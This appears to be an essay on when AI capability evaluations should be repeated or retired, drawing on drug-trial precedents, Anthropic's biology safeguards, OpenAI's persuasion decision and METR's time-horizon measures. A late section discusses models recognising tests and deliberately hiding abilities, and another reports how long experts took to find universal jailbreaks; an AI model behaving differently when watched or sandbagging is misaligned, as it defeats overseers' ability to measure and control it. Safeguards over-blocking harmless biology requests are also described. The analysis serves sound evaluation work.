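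Other repetition is better justified. Patients and doses differ, and the right dose of aprotinin is a real question because surgeons use more than one. But there is always another subgroup to ask about. ISIS-2 made this point by dividing its patients by star sign, and found that aspirin appeared slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra. Asking for evidence on a particular group is reasonable if there is prior reason to expect a different answer and if somebody would treat that group differently.

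A second decision-maker may also need its own evidence. After the first phase of the aprotinin registry, the French health authorities asked for more data on patients' characteristics and on the drug's effectiveness and safety. They were responsible for French patients and had not helped design the original registry. In AI, a government may reasonably want an independent test of a danger that a developer has already found in its own model, because the developer chose the test and has an interest in the result. This is a strong reason to run a first independent test, but it becomes much weaker after several have been run.

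People may also disagree about how good the evidence has to be. Boesen and Gluud cite an analysis of tranexamic acid for surgical bleeding in which the pooled results of all 128 trials were conclusive. The 38 trials with a low risk of bias showed a benefit but together had fewer patients than the analysts thought necessary, and the two trials that had registered their plans in advance were far from conclusive. All three readings are defensible, so a sceptic who can choose her standard after seeing the data can always ask for another trial.

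### Calls for research that no result would satisfy

Some people ask for more research because they gain from the delay. The tobacco industry is the best-documented case. In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused the disease and promised to pay for research into it. They set up a committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research and funded university scientists for decades.

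In 1964, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies kept calling the question open. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." A 1972 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described a strategy of creating doubt about the health charge without denying it, and of promoting research as the only way to resolve the question. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

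Many of the scientists who took the industry's money did respectable work, which made the strategy harder to attack, because a critic who looked at one grant at a time might have found nothing wrong. The problem was that the companies never committed to accepting any result.

An evaluator can ask anyone who wants another study to say in advance what result would change their mind. When French authorities requested data on aprotinin, they listed what they wanted to know, and the collection ended in October 2022. Someone who will not change their mind could still name a result from an impossible study, such as a trial that randomly assigns people to smoke for 30 years. The evaluator should therefore also check that somebody could run the study and finish it before the decision is due.

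What happens in the meantime also matters. European regulators suspended aprotinin while they reviewed BART, but the cigarette companies kept selling cigarettes. A developer that wants further study of a dangerous ability gains little by stalling if it keeps its safeguards on until the results arrive. If it wants to release the model without safeguards during the study, it might gain a lot by stalling and should have to meet a higher standard.

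An interested party may still be right. Bayer stood to gain from criticism of BART, but regulators with no stake in the drug made much the same criticism. The evaluator still has to consider whether the alleged flaw could change the answer.

### How health funders decide on another trial

British health researchers have tried to make these choices less dependent on argument by calculating the value of information. *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) reported on a trial run of the method in the National Health Service's research programme. The analyses were ready in time for the programme's funding decisions, but each took about six weeks of researcher time, which is a lot for a funder with many proposals to consider.

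*How to estimate the health benefits of additional research* (Claxton, Griffin and colleagues, 2015) presents a later, simpler version, which extends an ordinary meta-analysis to estimate separately the benefit of doing more research and the benefit of getting doctors to act on the research they have. For streptokinase in the early 1980s, the benefit of getting doctors to act was probably large. Similarly, if a developer has ignored an evaluator's finding, the evaluator might do more good by explaining it better than by repeating the test.

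*Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* reduced the calculation to nine inputs that a funding application can supply, including the number of patients, the cost of the study and how long its results will stay useful. The paper applied this method to a proposed trial of rehabilitation after shoulder surgery, in which patients would direct their own exercises from an early stage. A pilot study had found that this approach improved patients' scores by 5.5 points on a 100-point scale of pain and disability, with an interval from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. On that evidence, the new approach was probably better than standard care, but there was a 22% chance that it was worse.

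If it was worse, patients would lose about four points each on average. Multiplying by the 22% chance gives an expected loss of just under one point per patient, or 8,584 points a year among the 9,000 people who have the operation. Glynn and colleagues assumed that the answer would stay useful for 20 years, discounted later years, and left out the four and a half years before the trial could report. The total expected loss was then 87,727 points. The trial would cost about £1.8 million, or £21 for each point avoided.

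That total is an expected value of perfect information, so a real trial would achieve less and each point would cost more than £21. The funder also has to judge what a point of shoulder pain is worth. The application succeeded, but the calculation was only part of the case for it.

The same calculation shows how little another trial can add when a question is nearly settled. If the pilot had found the same 5.5-point benefit with an interval from 2 to 9 points better, the chance that the new approach was worse would be about one in a thousand. Perfect information would then gain only about five points a year in total across all 9,000 patients, and the same £1.8 million trial would cost well over £30,000 for each point gained.

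## What is left to measure once a dangerous capability is assumed

A health funder can turn down another trial because earlier ones have nearly answered the question, but AI developers have stopped investigating some questions well before anyone answered them. A developer that can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous ability may assume the model has it, put safeguards in place and test something else. Anthropic did this for capabilities related to biological weapons and has explained its reasoning in unusual detail.

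### How Anthropic came to assume the danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. The early versions mainly committed Anthropic to protecting a model more strictly if it could do certain dangerous things. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, also applied if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was well below the threshold.

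Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards when it released the model in May 2025, but applied them anyway. The company's chief scientist told Time that in internal tests the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). The safeguards include classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of content about weapons. They also include more than 100 security controls that make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on these safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them.

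Anthropic said at the time that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later, no test had led it to do so. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

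Anthropic reports that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost without waiting for proof, so the ambiguity did little harm inside the company. It did more harm outside, because Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other developers to act too. The company concedes that its own uncertainty made for a weak case.

### From thresholds to risk reports

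In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the fixed list of controls for each future level of ability. For each threshold, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic separately lists what it will do regardless of what its competitors do. For weapons that already exist, it will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

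It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to include an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards and an explanation of whether the models' benefits justify that risk. A pass-or-fail test shows only whether a model has reached a certain level of capability. Capability tests alone aren't enough for the report, because the remaining risk also depends on who might misuse the model and how well the safeguards work.

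Anthropic had already made a similar change for a different danger. Its old policy required a written case on the risk of sabotage by AI systems once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this work, but found the ability increasingly hard to rule out and the assessments more subjective than it liked. It wrote the sabotage report anyway. When the work a threshold would require is manageable, doing it can be easier than proving that a model is not yet close to the threshold.

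*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes a further reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to take very burdensome measures or even pause development, so it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The new policy weakens that incentive by dropping the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund disliked this at first but became more positive on closer reading, mainly because the reports make the company's reasoning public. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review only if a model can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version of its report, although a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at other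 times.

An outsider can check whether a company kept a promise to act at a certain test score, but it is much harder to prove that a long argument about remaining risk should have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic gave up some accountability to describe what it knows more honestly, which is worthwhile only if capable outsiders read the reports and say where they disagree.

### A worn-out test can leave the question open

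A test is saturated when models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. An evaluator should stop relying on a saturated test, but the question she was using it to answer may still be open.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI shortly after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about their biology tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three public sets that developers used most, two were largely saturated. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical laboratory problems that are hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best models scored higher.

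Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous. Some questions are far from anything an attacker would face. One set asks the model to find artificial errors in published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The written tests also can't measure manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, and sceptics consider the lack of these the most important obstacle.

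They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stricter safeguards because the danger remained plausible.

If nearly every new model gets a high score on a test whether it is dangerous or not, the test is saturated. The likelihood ratio from the earlier calculations is then close to 1, so the score hardly changes anyone's estimate, and the same would be true for later models. An evaluator who retires such a test should record why. If no result would change the decision, the question is closed for that decision. But if the reason is that the test no longer separates models, the question is still open, and anyone who needs the answer will have to build a better test.

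Secrecy makes this harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic gave the threshold for one of its trials as a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet, and those people scored 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. The company hadn't published the scale, which is hardly dangerous to release, unlike some other details.

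### Which biology tests Anthropic still runs

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's cards from 2026 distinguish two levels of danger in biology and chemistry. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one. In the scenario Anthropic's policy describes, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, the experts number a few hundred worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

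| Test or question | What Anthropic does now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests of biological knowledge | No longer relies on them to show that risk is low | Models pass most of them, and a pass doesn't show that the risk is high |
| Whether a model can help novices make known weapons (CB-1) | Assumes it for the leading models | It can't rule the danger out and already has safeguards |
| Trials in which people draft plans with and without AI | Runs them on models less capable than its best | It has not decided which safeguards those models need |
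| Laboratory trials with novices | Has supported one, outside the release process | They are slow, and the results were ambiguous |
| Whether a model can replace rare experts (CB-2) | Tests it with human experts and automated tasks | The answer affects how wide a range of biology the safeguards should cover |

Evaluators now ask about experts instead of novices. As of MCNAIR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test for the higher level was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8.

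Anthropic has also found the new threshold hard to apply. It judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, fell short of CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

For other models, Anthropic has taken the shortcut of comparing a new model with one that experts have already assessed. It judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8. Later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Such comparisons save a great deal of work,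 but they carry over any mistake in the original assessment, which for Mythos 5.1 may have rested on very few experts.

The events of 2025 may be happening again at the higher level. If a model reached CB-2, the policy would require protections as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. Anthropic has already put "expanded biological safeguards" on Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with safeguards for general users, and on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. If those cover most of what the policy would require, a finding that a model had reached CB-2 would change less than it seems. Anthropic would also have to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early, but it could do that now.

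### Whether the safeguards hold

Once a developer assumes that its model is dangerous, the remaining risk depends mostly on the model's safeguards. The earlier example assumed a fully effective safeguard, but no real safeguard is. Suppose a model is 95% likely to be dangerous and, if it is, would do 100 units of harm without safeguards. A safeguard that stops 90% of the harm leaves an expected harm of 9.5 units, and one that stops half leaves 47.5.

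Suppose the developer doesn't know which of these filters it has and thinks the two equally likely. It can add a second layer for 10 units, which would bring a weak filter up to 90% and do nothing for a strong one. Without a test, it should add the layer, for a total expected loss of 19.5. With a perfect test of the filter, it would add the layer only if the filter was weak, and the expected loss would fall to 14.5. The test is therefore worth up to 5 units, while a perfect test of the model's ability was worth only 0.5 in the earlier example with the same 95% estimate.

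AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how well real safeguards hold up against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards that work across many harmful requests. AISI found one in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. More capable models were not reliably better protected. Progress in safeguards depended on how much work the developer had put in, and protection was often much weaker for kinds of misuse that had received less attention.

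A pass-or-fail result would have hidden this difference, because both models failed. The number of hours is more useful, but its meaning depends on the attacker. Seven hours of specialist work may be more than most novices could manage, but it would be a small effort for a state's hackers. ASL-3 also relies partly on Anthropic noticing new jailbreaks and fixing the weaknesses behind them, so an evaluator would want to know how long an attacker could keep using a jailbreak, as well as how long it took to find.

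Safeguards can also block too much. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that diverted requests on some topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company reduced the biology blocks by about 85% two months after the release, but still barred work that can serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology.

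Evidence about harmless requests thus led to a change in a safeguard within two months, after years of testing what novices can do had not. The evaluator's next job is to check the looser filter, because a large fall in blocked requests shows that fewer biologists are complaining but not whether the filter now misses more dangerous requests. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described another way to reduce the burden on researchers, which is to let organisations doing beneficial biomedical work apply for access to the version without the general safeguards. The vetting of applicants is therefore also worth testing.

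### How long a safeguard helps

A developer can filter requests to a model it runs on its own computers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't undo the release. The safeguards on a closed model therefore matter most until an open-weight model can do the same things.

Going by the midpoints of AISI's estimated ranges, safeguards on a new leading model kept an ability out of general circulation for about eight months through most of 2025, and for about five and a half months by July 2026. These estimates come from AISI's work on hacking, and the delay could be longer or shorter in biology.

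The shrinking gap limits what a slow study can achieve. If the older estimate also held for biology, people could download models about as capable as those in Active Site's laboratory trial around the time the trial's results came out. Even a clear finding of danger would then have come too late for anyone to keep that level of ability behind filters.

Testing can still help governments prepare once a dangerous capability is assumed. Results from today's best closed model help forecast what anyone will be able to download in about half a year, and a health ministry or a bank can use those months to strengthen defences that don't depend on the developer. Comparing the leading open and closed models every few months would show whether the gap between them was still closing, so an evaluator doesn't need to test every closed model for this purpose.

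The gap also affects developers' own decisions. A company may argue that its model adds little risk because others already offer the same abilities, which Anthropic's policy calls a marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies on one to justify going ahead when the overall risk from AI is high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the oversight trust must also approve the report. An evaluator who has measured the gap independently can check whether the company skewed the comparison by choosing the rival that makes it look best.

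### OpenAI and persuasion

Anthropic stopped trying to prove one danger but kept the safeguards against it. OpenAI's decision on persuasion is more controversial, because in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework that governs whether it can release a model.

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework* listed persuasion as one of four risks to test before release, and the company rated several models "medium" on it. In its tests, judges ranked the models' arguments on contested topics above those of about 80% to 90% of people. The revised framework of April 2025 tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability in a way that closely tracks the harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave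 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement on the list but removed persuasion. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and models, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

Persuasion fits these criteria badly. Propaganda is old, its effects build up slowly, and nobody knows how to convert a score in an argument test into a number of deaths. If no score would have led OpenAI to delay a model, the test was little use for that decision, and it was sensible to stop running it.

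Critics answered that the criteria were too narrow. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, argued that it ignored especially exposed people, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. A test before release can also still affect what the company releases, whereas rules for users take effect only after release and only on the company's own services.

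*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), by AISI researchers and their colleagues, later supplied the measurements that this argument had lacked. In its three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, moved opinions by less than one percentage point on average. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

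These results support both sides. They show that the effect is real and lasting, and that it comes with more false claims, so persuasion was not a settled question in April 2025. They also suggest that testing each new flagship model before release was the wrong way to study it. With extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a political campaign or a government wouldn't need OpenAI's best model or its permission. The experiments are limited because the participants were paid and knew they were talking to an AI. Outside a study, most people may not spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot.

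Other developers have made different choices about what to measure. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities that its safety framework tracks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, but the company does test for it. Its card for Opus 5.5 reports that a version with reduced safety training was better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. The next card also included the test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November review of that card, covers influence campaigns under the safety of AI agents, separately from the evaluations that the scaling policy requires. OpenAI has settled the question for its own release decisions, but it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that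 developers of the most advanced models must assess. The regulator has different decisions to make and has kept the question open.

### When models recognise a test

In most tests, evaluators assume that the model will behave the same way when people use it. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, such as an unusually neat scenario or a company that doesn't exist. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of the cases tested. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

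A harmless test result could be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a badly behaved model would do something harmful in one in ten scenarios, but never when it suspected a test. An evaluator runs 100 scenarios and sees no harm. If the model never suspected a test, it would have had about a one in 38,000 chance of producing that result, so she could practically rule out that kind of model. If it suspected a test in 96 of the scenarios, only the other four could have revealed harm, and it would pass all four about 66% of the time. An evaluator who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was badly behaved should still see a chance of nearly 7%.

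That is the worst case. A model can suspect that it is being tested and behave no differently. It might also suspect a test just as often when it is working for real customers, in which case the scenarios are still a fair sample. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, and whether it behaves differently when it does. She can't learn either of these from more scenarios of the same kind.

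A model's suspicion that it is being watched makes a clean result less informative, but it weakens a bad result less. If the model does something harmful despite that suspicion, the evaluator still learns something, though she should check whether it acted that way because it took the scenario for a game. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour, and lists as one limitation of this argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

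A model that hides its abilities would affect some of the remaining questions in biology more than others. If it hid its ability to help novices, little would change, because Anthropic already assumes that ability. Hiding abilities is also unlikely to distort tests of filters much, since separate classifiers do much of the blocking. It could more easily distort a judgement that a model falls short of CB-2, because part of the evidence is the model's mistakes, which could be deliberate. An evaluator who relies on such mistakes should look for signs that the model was trying its best.

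### Conceding too soon and testing too long

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous ability no longer has to fund slow trials or publish an embarrassing result, and it can present the decision as caution. Ho and Berg warn that developers have an incentive to test too little or to report too low a risk, since a finding of danger brings extra work. Conceding the ability can also serve this incentive, because it makes further testing look unnecessary. Legislators, developers of open-weight models and others then lose a measurement they might have used.

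The opposite complaint is that waiting for more evidence leaves people unprotected. If Anthropic had waited for conclusive evidence before applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4, the model would have gone without them for at least nine months. Frequent testing can also displace more thorough testing. Anthropic found that its original three-month schedule had this effect, and it relaxed the schedule in 2024.

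The complaint about delay doesn't apply to a developer that puts its safeguards in place first, as Anthropic did. The developer then only has to choose which tests are most worth running. For Anthropic, that means studying the filters and the higher threshold before trying again to prove that novices benefit.

The concession about novices is fairly easy to believe because Anthropic took on burdens to address the danger. It built the filters, accepted complaints about harmless requests that they blocked, and offered a bounty to people who could defeat them. A developer that conceded a danger and added no protection would deserve much less trust. So would one that did neither. For example, when Ho and Berg wrote their review, they could find no published information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether those companies had tested for biological risks at all.

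Developers may not concede the next threshold as readily. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the weights of models that can replace rare experts to a standard designed to stop state-backed hackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. If it declared that a model had reached CB-2, it might have to admit that it was not following its own advice. The incentive that Williams and Freund found in the old policy is weaker in the new one, but it remains. An outside evaluator with time for one biology study would therefore do better to check the judgement that a model is still below CB-2 than to retest an ability that the developer has already conceded.

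## When new models make an old finding unreliable

Anthropic has to reassess with each new leading model whether it could replace rare experts. It doesn't have to keep checking its assumption that these models can help novices, because nobody expects a more capable model to lose that ability. A finding that a model can't do something may stop being a useful guide as soon as the next model comes out, while a positive finding usually stays true. An evaluator who closes a question on a negative finding therefore needs to decide when to revisit it.

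### What can reopen a positive finding

Positive findings sometimes reverse on individual tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. This seldom makes anyone safer, because an attacker can keep using the older model for as long as its developer offers it, or indefinitely if the weights are public.

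More often, the finding still holds but the decision based on it should be reconsidered. In the earlier example with two safeguards, the developer paid 10 units for the full one because the basic one had an expected cost of 14, which was its price of 4 plus a 10% chance of losing 100 to a severe ability. If someone improves the basic safeguard so that it also stops three-quarters of the severe harm, its expected cost falls to 6.5 and the developer should switch to it.

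A change in price or severity can also justify a stronger safeguard. A developer that put the chance of a severe ability at only 3% would choose the basic safeguard, at an expected cost of 7. It should switch to the full safeguard if the price of that safeguard falls from 10 to 6, or if the loss from a severe ability rises from 100 to 250. Testing again whether the model is dangerous at all would not help with any of these decisions.

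### How long a negative finding lasts

Suppose a test leaves a 1% chance that the leading models have a certain dangerous ability. If they don't have it, it appears at a rate of 0.5% a month. With p₀ as the starting probability and λ as the monthly rate, the probability after t months is:

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p₀)e^(−λt)

The developer's threshold is again 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A flag from the evaluator's test multiplies the odds by 4, so it can raise them to the threshold only if they were already at least 1 to 36, a probability of 1/37 (2.7%). p(t) reaches 1/37 at t = ln(0.99 × 37/36)/0.005, or about 3.5 months. Until then, the developer would leave the safeguard off regardless of the retest's result.

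A retest after 3.5 months could change the decision, but it might not be worth its cost. If the retest costs 2 units, and the safeguard and the loss are still 10 and 100 units, the retest breaks even after about nine months. After 19 months without a retest, the probability reaches 10% and the developer should add the safeguard.

All these waits shorten in proportion if λ rises, and it may have risen recently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The table applies those multiples to the example, but a particular dangerous ability may not speed up by the same factor as general capabilities.

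| Monthly rate (λ) | Retest can first change the decision | Retest costing 2 units breaks even | Add the safeguard without a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.5 months | 9.1 months | 19 months |
| 0.65% (1.3 times) | 2.7 months | 7.0 months | 15 months |
| 1% (2 times) | 1.7 months | 4.6 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.5% (3 times) | 1.2 months | 3.0 months | 6.4 months |

The wait before the first retest also depends on the tests. If the original test had left a 2% chance of danger instead of 1%, a retest could change the decision after six weeks. A better test, with a likelihood ratio above 11, could change it immediately.

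A steady monthly rate is a simplification, because new abilities appear when new models are released. If a leading model comes out every two months and each has a 1% chance of introducing the ability, the probability is 2% after the first release, which is still too low to justify retesting, and 3% after the second, which is high enough.

λ is the hardest number to estimate, but an evaluator can estimate it better by finding out why the model failed. If the model made mistakes that newer models tend not to make, the finding may soon become unreliable. If the task required something no model can supply, such as a steady hand, the finding could stay reliable for years.

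### Why the novices failed

In Active Site's biology trial, novices with AI did no better overall than novices without it, but the trial didn't establish why. Some people thought practical skill was the obstacle, and others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. To find out, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what they found.

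One of the five tasks begins with planning that a person can do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, so most of the difficulty seemed to lie in the practical work.

However, many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and some used the wrong ones. Judging by each person's last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 had chosen the right materials, and that four of those had used the wrong method. Of the other 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right materials and method, and they had then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished.

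That figure is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and the older models performed much worse on badly written questions. The trial's result is therefore a less reliable guide to current models than it would be if practical skill had been the only obstacle.

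The reanalysis gives a reason to ask the forecasters again, since they had expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to show hardly any change. It doesn't show that novices would succeed today. More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed, and good advice on a screen may not help someone who can't carry it out. The researchers did the reanalysis with existing records, without recruiting anyone.

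### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that early-2025 models made experienced software developers 19% slower in a METR trial. By February 2026, METR had data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up materially. It also concluded that this type of randomised trial could no longer measure the effect reliably.

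One reason was that some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks from the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI would halve the time for four of them without affecting the rest. AI would save her two of the ten hours. If she withholds those four tasks, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

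Many developers had also started to run several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task misleading. If a developer works on three one-hour tasks at the same time and finishes them all after 90 minutes, each task has taken 50% longer than it would have alone, but she has done three hours' work in half the time.

METR believes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested, so an evaluator who simply repeated the 2025 trial could have confirmed the old finding after it had stopped being true. METR is changing the design and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. The developers' reluctance to work without AI was a sign that the finding needed another look, and an evaluator can track refusals in any trial with human participants with almost no extra effort.

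### Time horizons and the missing hard tasks

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model takes. METR gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and tries each one several times. It then fits a curve to the results, as a note by METR explains:

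P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and 29% of the time on 30-hour ones.

To estimate h well, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it had too few, because none of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

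Because there were so few hard tasks, the results on easy ones also had too much influence. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve became steeper.

Even an estimate this rough can change a forecaster's mind. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that after seeing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, even though she didn't take the number literally. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

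In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original tests had shown that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

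The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to nearly five months of progress. An evaluator can therefore use the trend to decide how often to retest, but shouldn't expect it to predict the month when a model will reach a particular level.

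The new tests also include work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. These negative findings may also soon be out of date. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

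Replacing an outdated test costs money and makes old results harder to compare with new ones. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR enlarged its earlier set of tasks in January and acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026). An evaluator who introduces a new test should also run a few older models on it, so that she doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

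### When an old model can do more than before

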